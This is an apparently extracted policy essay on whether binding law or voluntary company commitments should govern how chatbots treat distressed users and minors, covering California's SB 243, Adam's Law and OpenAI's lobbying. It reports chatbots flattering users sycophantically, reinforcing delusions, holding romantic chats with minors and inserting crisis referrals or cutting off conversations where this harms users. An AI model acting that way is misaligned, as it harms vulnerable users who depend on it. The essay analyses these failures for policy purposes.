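| November 2025 | Character.AI | An end to open-ended conversations for under-18s | More lawsuits and the FTC inquiry |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Helpline notices in Claude, triggered by a classifier | California's SB 243, due to take effect within weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter default settings | The final weeks of debate on Adam's Law |

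Pressure probably prompted at least some of these steps, because it is very unlikely that all four companies were about to act anyway. The timing alone doesn't prove this. OpenAI released its parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, so it had probably started work on them before the lawsuit.

In the clearest case, Reuters revealed that Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* reports that Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other companies. Meta then said it would change how its chatbots respond to teenagers. According to ITIF, it has since barred teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

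A company can change course faster than a legislature can, as OpenAI showed in September 2025. In August it had said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reports that weeks later OpenAI promised to contact parents or authorities if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, and said that it put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy. The parental controls released that month were more limited than the promise, because parents could receive alerts only if they had linked their accounts. CHILD USA, a child protection group, criticised the controls for being opt-in and for relying on imperfect detection.

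ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, partly addresses the first criticism. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates they are under 18, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. The company's published rules for younger users prohibit romantic engagement and encouraging emotional dependence. Within two months, Common Sense Media had tested the product and rated it an "unacceptable risk".

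OpenAI has also loosened its restrictions. On 14 October 2025, the day after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica and other mature content from December. He acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed bill, presented the announcement as proof that AI companies put profit first. The announcement falls short of proof, because the change applied only to adults and Altman said the company now had better tools for handling mental health problems. But OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that those tools were good enough.

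There is less evidence of voluntary commitments from the other two companies, Google and xAI. Google has adopted child safety features for Gemini, but they are hard to link to a dated promise about users in distress. xAI appears to have made no comparable public commitment, although the FTC included it in the September 2025 inquiry.

### The case for binding rules

One argument for legislation is that engagement is profitable, so a company that competes for users' time will spend too little on safeguards that might shorten a conversation. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the leaked Meta documents, in which the stated aim of messaging users first was to "improve re-engagement and user retention". *AB 2023* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes research in which people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and wanted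 to use it again. The researchers concluded that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

ITIF cites similar research for the opposite purpose. It argues that because users prefer sycophantic models, even ones that give bad advice, removing the flattery would take away what many people came for. That may be a fair point about a chatbot that praises someone's poetry, but it doesn't justify relying on the market, because customers who enjoy the flattery won't leave a company over it.

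Companies do have some commercial reasons to be careful. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) argue that a firm with stronger commitments to users' welfare may gain an advantage with safety-conscious consumers, business customers and regulators. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and Character.AI ended its conversations with teenagers, though it must have lost users as a result. The incentive problem is probably worst for companion apps, because they sell the relationship itself. A company that charges a flat subscription for a general-purpose assistant gains little from longer conversations, unless it also sells advertising.

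A second premise, that voluntary commitments bind only the companies willing to make them, is hard to dispute. In MIRROR-Eval, the share of conversations with five or more flags ranged from 10% to 92.5%, so the better companies' efforts had not brought the others up to the same standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, citing the popularity of apps for romantic and sexual roleplay.

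The group expects Character.AI's technology to be licensed after the company's bankruptcy, with Disney making the first bid and hiring many of the staff. A licensee would not have to keep Character.AI's promise about under-18s unless the deal required it, whereas a statute would apply to whoever took over the chatbot.

But existing statutes leave adults largely dependent on operators' promises. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* notes that companion laws often require a suicide protocol for everyone but restrict other design features only for minors. The institute's research found that chatbots can reinforce detachment from reality or escalate distress in users of any age. The woman in her first manic episode would still have to rely on whatever safeguards her chatbot's operator had chosen to adopt.

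Outsiders can check some of what companies report about themselves, although supporters of legislation say they cannot. Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT for Teens because anyone can open an account and read the replies. But outsiders cannot see whether the detection system flagged a user or what a reviewer then decided. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Raine family's complaint alleges OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged Adam's messages about self-harm but the chatbot never ended the conversations. If the allegation is right, the public learned of those flags only through a lawsuit.

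A law improves transparency only if it requires companies to disclose useful information. The public will learn little about missed cases from California's referral count and confidential audit reports, so a binding rule can reveal almost as little about them as a voluntary commitment.

Finally, a company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments were largely ineffective in social media. Neither source measures how well companies have kept promises about users in distress. Companies have mostly added safeguards for these users since 2024, and Altman's announcement is the nearest thing to a clear retreat.

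A promise that looks false can also lead to a lawsuit, such as the states' consumer protection suits against OpenAI. But a company can avoid such suits by announcing a policy change or by promising very little. The threat of a suit therefore encourages companies to describe their safeguards accurately, but doesn't require them to have any.

Together, the four premises support some kind of legal duty, but not necessarily the one that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, which is a duty of care with published evaluations to show that a company has met it. The group's claim that OpenAI could probably have caught the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before launch under such a law is doubtful. OpenAI was already describing stronger protections on self-harm and eating disorders as part of the product, so it had presumably tested them in some way. A duty to evaluate would have helped only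 if the required test resembled the one Common Sense Media ran.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* compares its proposed duty of care to the federal laws on vehicle and consumer product safety, which Congress passed because lawsuits and voluntary assurances were not enough. The comparison supports acting before every cause of harm is understood. It also shows that detailed rules matter, since carmakers must meet specific standards for brakes and seat belts as well as take reasonable care.

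### The case for voluntary commitments

ITIF makes the fullest case for leaving most of the work to companies and parents. It wants industry coalitions to agree on baseline standards, including how a chatbot should escalate when a user talks about self-harm. But it also supports laws that require crisis referrals, and it wants Congress to require AI companions in roles such as teacher or therapist to report abuse.

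ITIF first argues that the science is unsettled. It notes that cigarettes harm every child who smokes them, whereas chatbots differ from one another and researchers have not shown health effects of a similar size. It favors funding more research before restricting the technology. The Virginia report accepts that the evidence is still developing but concludes that the risks already visible justify legislation, because science alone cannot provide answers in time.

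Both positions are reasonable for different rules. Nobody needs to know how often chatbots cause delusions to decide that a chatbot should respond properly when a user says she wants to die. A ban on companions for everyone under 18 needs much better evidence, because it would take them away from millions of people who may be fine. Companies hold most of the data that would settle the question, so waiting for the science without requiring disclosure could take a very long time.

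A second worry is that statutes make early mistakes hard to correct. For example, the June 2026 draft of Adam's Law set children's chats by default to a mode that deleted their history within 48 hours. That protects privacy, but it also prevents a chatbot from connecting a child's remark about sleep on Monday with one about food on Friday. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2026) argued that memory helps ChatGPT to "recognize concerning patterns" and apply safeguards consistently. The company has a commercial interest in memory, but the research on dispersed cues gives its argument some support.

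Legislatures can correct such mistakes, sometimes quickly. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and within months the California Senate Judiciary Committee was considering a bill to expand it. Adam's Law then changed SB 243's rule on how an operator knows that a user is a child. How hard a mistake is to correct depends on the legal form. An agency can revise a regulation in months, while amending an ordinary statute takes another legislative vote and amending a ballot measure may take a two-thirds majority. This is a reason to put technical detail in regulations, which California declined to do.

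The most serious objection is that a company that might be sued after any conversation about suicide has a reason to keep those conversations short. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Miers and Yeh, argues that providers will recommend the 988 crisis line at the first sign of distress, or end the conversation, whether or not that helps. Some users already know about the crisis line and turned to a chatbot because they wanted something else. Miers and Yeh say that social media companies responded to similar pressure by restricting discussion of suicide, which pushed people into places with less support. ITIF expects a vague duty of care to have the same effect.

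The exposure therapy simulations show that models insert crisis resources where these do harm, but they don't show that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Other evidence points against that explanation. OpenAI improved GPT-5's replies to distressed users, with help from clinicians, two months after the Raine family sued the company. Meta responded to bad publicity by steering teenagers towards expert resources and away from talking to the chatbot about self-harm, so companies can act defensively without a statute.

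Miers and Yeh also overstate what current law demands. They say the law rests on the premise that providers must prevent suicide, but SB 243 requires a protocol, and an operator can comply even if a user dies. They propose considering liability shields like Section 230's, along with public funding for better detection. A broad shield would remove the pressure that preceded several steps companies have taken since 2024. A narrower one, which protects a company only if it handles these conversations well, would address their concern while preserving much more of that pressure.

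Small firms worry about litigation and the cost of following different state laws. The American Innovators Network said that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that smaller companies would struggle to absorb. These concerns support a common rule or lighter duties for small operators, but they don't show that a small companion app should be free to ignore a suicidal user, who is in just as much danger whatever the company's size.

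The last argument is about people who have no other mental health support. ITIF reports that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. Brookings' *How should we approach chatbots mental health and privacy concerns* cites a survey in which about 13% of US adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice. Miers and Yeh report that more than 92% of such users in a study of 12- to 21-year-olds found the advice helpful. They also cite a study of over 1,000 Replika users in which 30 people said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Both findings are based on users' own accounts, without a comparison group, but a regulator shouldn't dismiss them.

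Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025) applies this argument to the CHAT Act, a Senate bill that would have required parental consent for a child's account and immediate notice to parents of any suicidal ideation. The argument is strong against bans and automatic alerts but weak against a duty to respond well, since a user with no therapist has the most to gain from a chatbot that meets a minimum standard.

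Voluntary policies can also cut people off from a product. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to minors, though no statute required it, and Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18. For a company worried about its reputation, excluding a vulnerable group may be the cheapest safeguard. A law could at least require such a company to give its existing users notice and a route to other help.

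ITIF's position is closer to a binding standard than its emphasis on self-regulation suggests. It praises Utah's HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots, for its condition that a chatbot pose no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would, which is a demanding outcome standard. ITIF would also place extra restrictions on general-purpose chatbots that have not been shown to handle suicidal conversations safely. It mainly opposes age checks for everyone, time limits, content restrictions and rules on sycophancy. Its opposition to sycophancy rules is the hardest to defend, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusional user may cause harm without discussing any forbidden subject.

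### The California episode

Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI went from opposing a California bill on children and chatbots to supporting one. Supporters of voluntary commitments and supporters of binding rules can both cite this change as evidence for their position.

In 2025 California's legislature considered two bills, AB 1064 and the milder SB 243. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) found that four industry groups reported spending about $500,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, which supported AB 1064, reported about $95,000 between them. All these sums included lobbying on other bills. The American Innovators Network, led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, also spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements about California politics. Over two dozen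 of them attacked AB 1064, which the group said would "hurt classrooms".

After the legislature weakened SB 243, several industry groups came to accept it, but three original supporters, Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, withdrew their support shortly before the final vote. The paediatricians warned that, without independent audits, the bill risked "becoming an empty gesture". Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, replied that he would have preferred the strongest possible protections but needed votes and a signature to pass any. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

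Common Sense Media blamed the veto on lobbying in a statement titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. According to Ballotpedia, it then filed a ballot initiative on 22 October that would have prohibited minors from using certain chatbots and set damages for harm. OpenAI filed a competing initiative in December. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law and that, under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail.

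On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required age assurance, annual risk assessments, independent audits, and alerts to parents if a child showed signs of self-harm. The state attorney general would have enforced it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters and parents, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license" to operate, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Padilla objected to writing the rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise.

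Other child safety groups were more hostile. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two of them warned that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could shield companies from liability for children's mental health. In March a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a coalition member, said it would limit families' ability to sue and let the companies responsible for harm write their own rules.

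The coalition promoting the measure asked child safety groups for support without mentioning OpenAI, its biggest funder, so some groups signed up without knowing of the connection, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The connection was public. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a filing with the state, gives the committee's name as "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people check campaign filings before they sign a letter about child safety, and the omission gave the groups a reason to distrust the coalition.

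By April OpenAI and Common Sense Media had paused the campaign but kept the committee open. Legislators used the measure's framework for SB 1119, and OpenAI joined the negotiations, which was a change of strategy. In 2025 Lehane had spoken favourably of proposals to stop states from regulating AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed state AI laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a source who described moments of "intense negotiation". An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't admit users under 18. The final law makes this exemption available to any operator that determines users' ages and excludes children.

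The legislature amended the bill on 17 and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom is also dated 28 August. According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that the late changes narrowed the situations in which families could sue, and that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom the same week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly. Nobody has shown that Altman's attempt to reach Newsom affected the text.

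The right to sue narrowed before the bill passed. The July version let a child who suffered actual harm sue over any violation. The California Senate describes the right in the final bill as covering violations related to crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and harmful replies. That appears to leave only public prosecutors able to act on a skipped risk assessment or audit. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

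The episode supports the case for binding rules in one important way. OpenAI offered more as regulation became a more serious prospect, moving from an initiative that mostly repeated existing law to a statute with audits and a right to sue. The company probably would not have accepted those terms in 2025.

A binding rule may also be less independent of the industry than it looks. In its letter, OpenAI praises the law's main requirements and says ChatGPT for Teens already puts the commitment behind them into practice. Turning a company's existing practice into law is still worthwhile, since OpenAI can no longer quietly abandon it and competitors have to match it. But a minimum standard negotiated this way tends to settle near what the largest companies already do, and smaller rivals then pay to catch up.

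Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that companies knew things legislators didn't, such as how memory helps a chatbot detect a pattern over several days. That is a good reason to consult companies and put their proposals and evidence on the public record. But in 2026 the most important bargaining happened in private, and outsiders still don't know which company asked for which change.

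### Mixed designs

Law and voluntary effort can be combined, with each used where it works better. In one arrangement, a statute sets the duty and an expert standards body writes the tests. The legislature would require, for example, that a chatbot recognise suicidal ideation and connect the user with human help. The standards body would specify the test conversations, the scoring and the pass mark, and revise them as models changed.

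American product safety law already backs voluntary standards with the threat of a binding rule. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary industry standard if it expects the standard to reduce the risk adequately and most companies to follow it. Otherwise it can write a rule itself. Chatbot standards would need the same threat behind them, because an industry committee with no deadline has little reason to finish writing one.

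The body would also need members whom companies don't pay, including clinicians, crisis counsellors and people who have used chatbots in a crisis. It should keep some test conversations unpublished. A public agency should formally adopt each edition of the tests, because private organisations shouldn't make law and voters need someone to hold responsible for the pass mark. The June draft of Adam's Law would have given the attorney general part of this role, regulating auditors' independence, eligibility and procedures, but not the power to set a required test result.

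A safe harbour would encourage companies to pass an independent audit by giving those that did some protection in court, such as immunity from punitive damages or a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. This would answer much of Miers and Yeh's concern. If a lawyer argued that a chatbot should have just displayed a phone number instead of asking a suicidal user a direct question and staying in the conversation, the operator could show that it had followed an approved method.

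Utah has tried a version of this with HB 452. ITIF describes the law's conditions as requirements, including that licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, but they serve mainly as a defence. A company that files and follows a written policy meeting the conditions can cite it against some claims. This protects users less than a defence based on test results would, because a company can follow a sensible policy and still have a dangerous chatbot.

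Whether a safe harbour helps users or only operators depends on its terms. Suppose an operator passes its audit in January, and in March releases an update that makes the chatbot agree with users' delusions. If the protection lasted two years, a family harmed in April would face an operator still shielded by an audit of the earlier version. The protection should therefore stop at any substantial modification and resume only when the operator has repeated the tests. It should never cover faults that the operator knew about and left in place, or incidents it concealed from the auditor. Injured users should be able to get compensation in any case, because even a careful operator can hurt someone.

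A safe harbour also relies heavily on auditors, whom the audited companies usually choose and pay. An auditor that fails too many clients will lose business. The state could assign auditors at random from its register, or retest a sample of approved products and remove auditors whose results the retests contradict. Without one of these checks, companies would get legal protection by hiring the auditors least likely to find a problem.

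Certification is the least restrictive of the mixed designs. An independent organisation tests products and awards a seal to those that pass, but uncertified products can stay on the market. Certification could start before any legislature acts and would let careful companies prove the kind of advantage Aaronson and Moreno describe. Common Sense Media already does something similar with its ratings, but a rating of "unacceptable risk" does not stop anyone from offering or using a product.

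A certification seal alone would do little for people in crisis. ITIF argues that most users ignore warning labels, and someone in distress is even less likely to compare certificates. Certification would work better if other institutions relied on it. Schools could buy only certified assistants, app stores could require a certificate before listing a companion app for teenagers, and insurers could charge uncertified operators more. App stores would have the widest effect, since many small companion apps depend on them to reach users. But if the stores refused to list uncertified apps, the certifier would in practice be setting a minimum standard and would need the same public oversight as a regulator.
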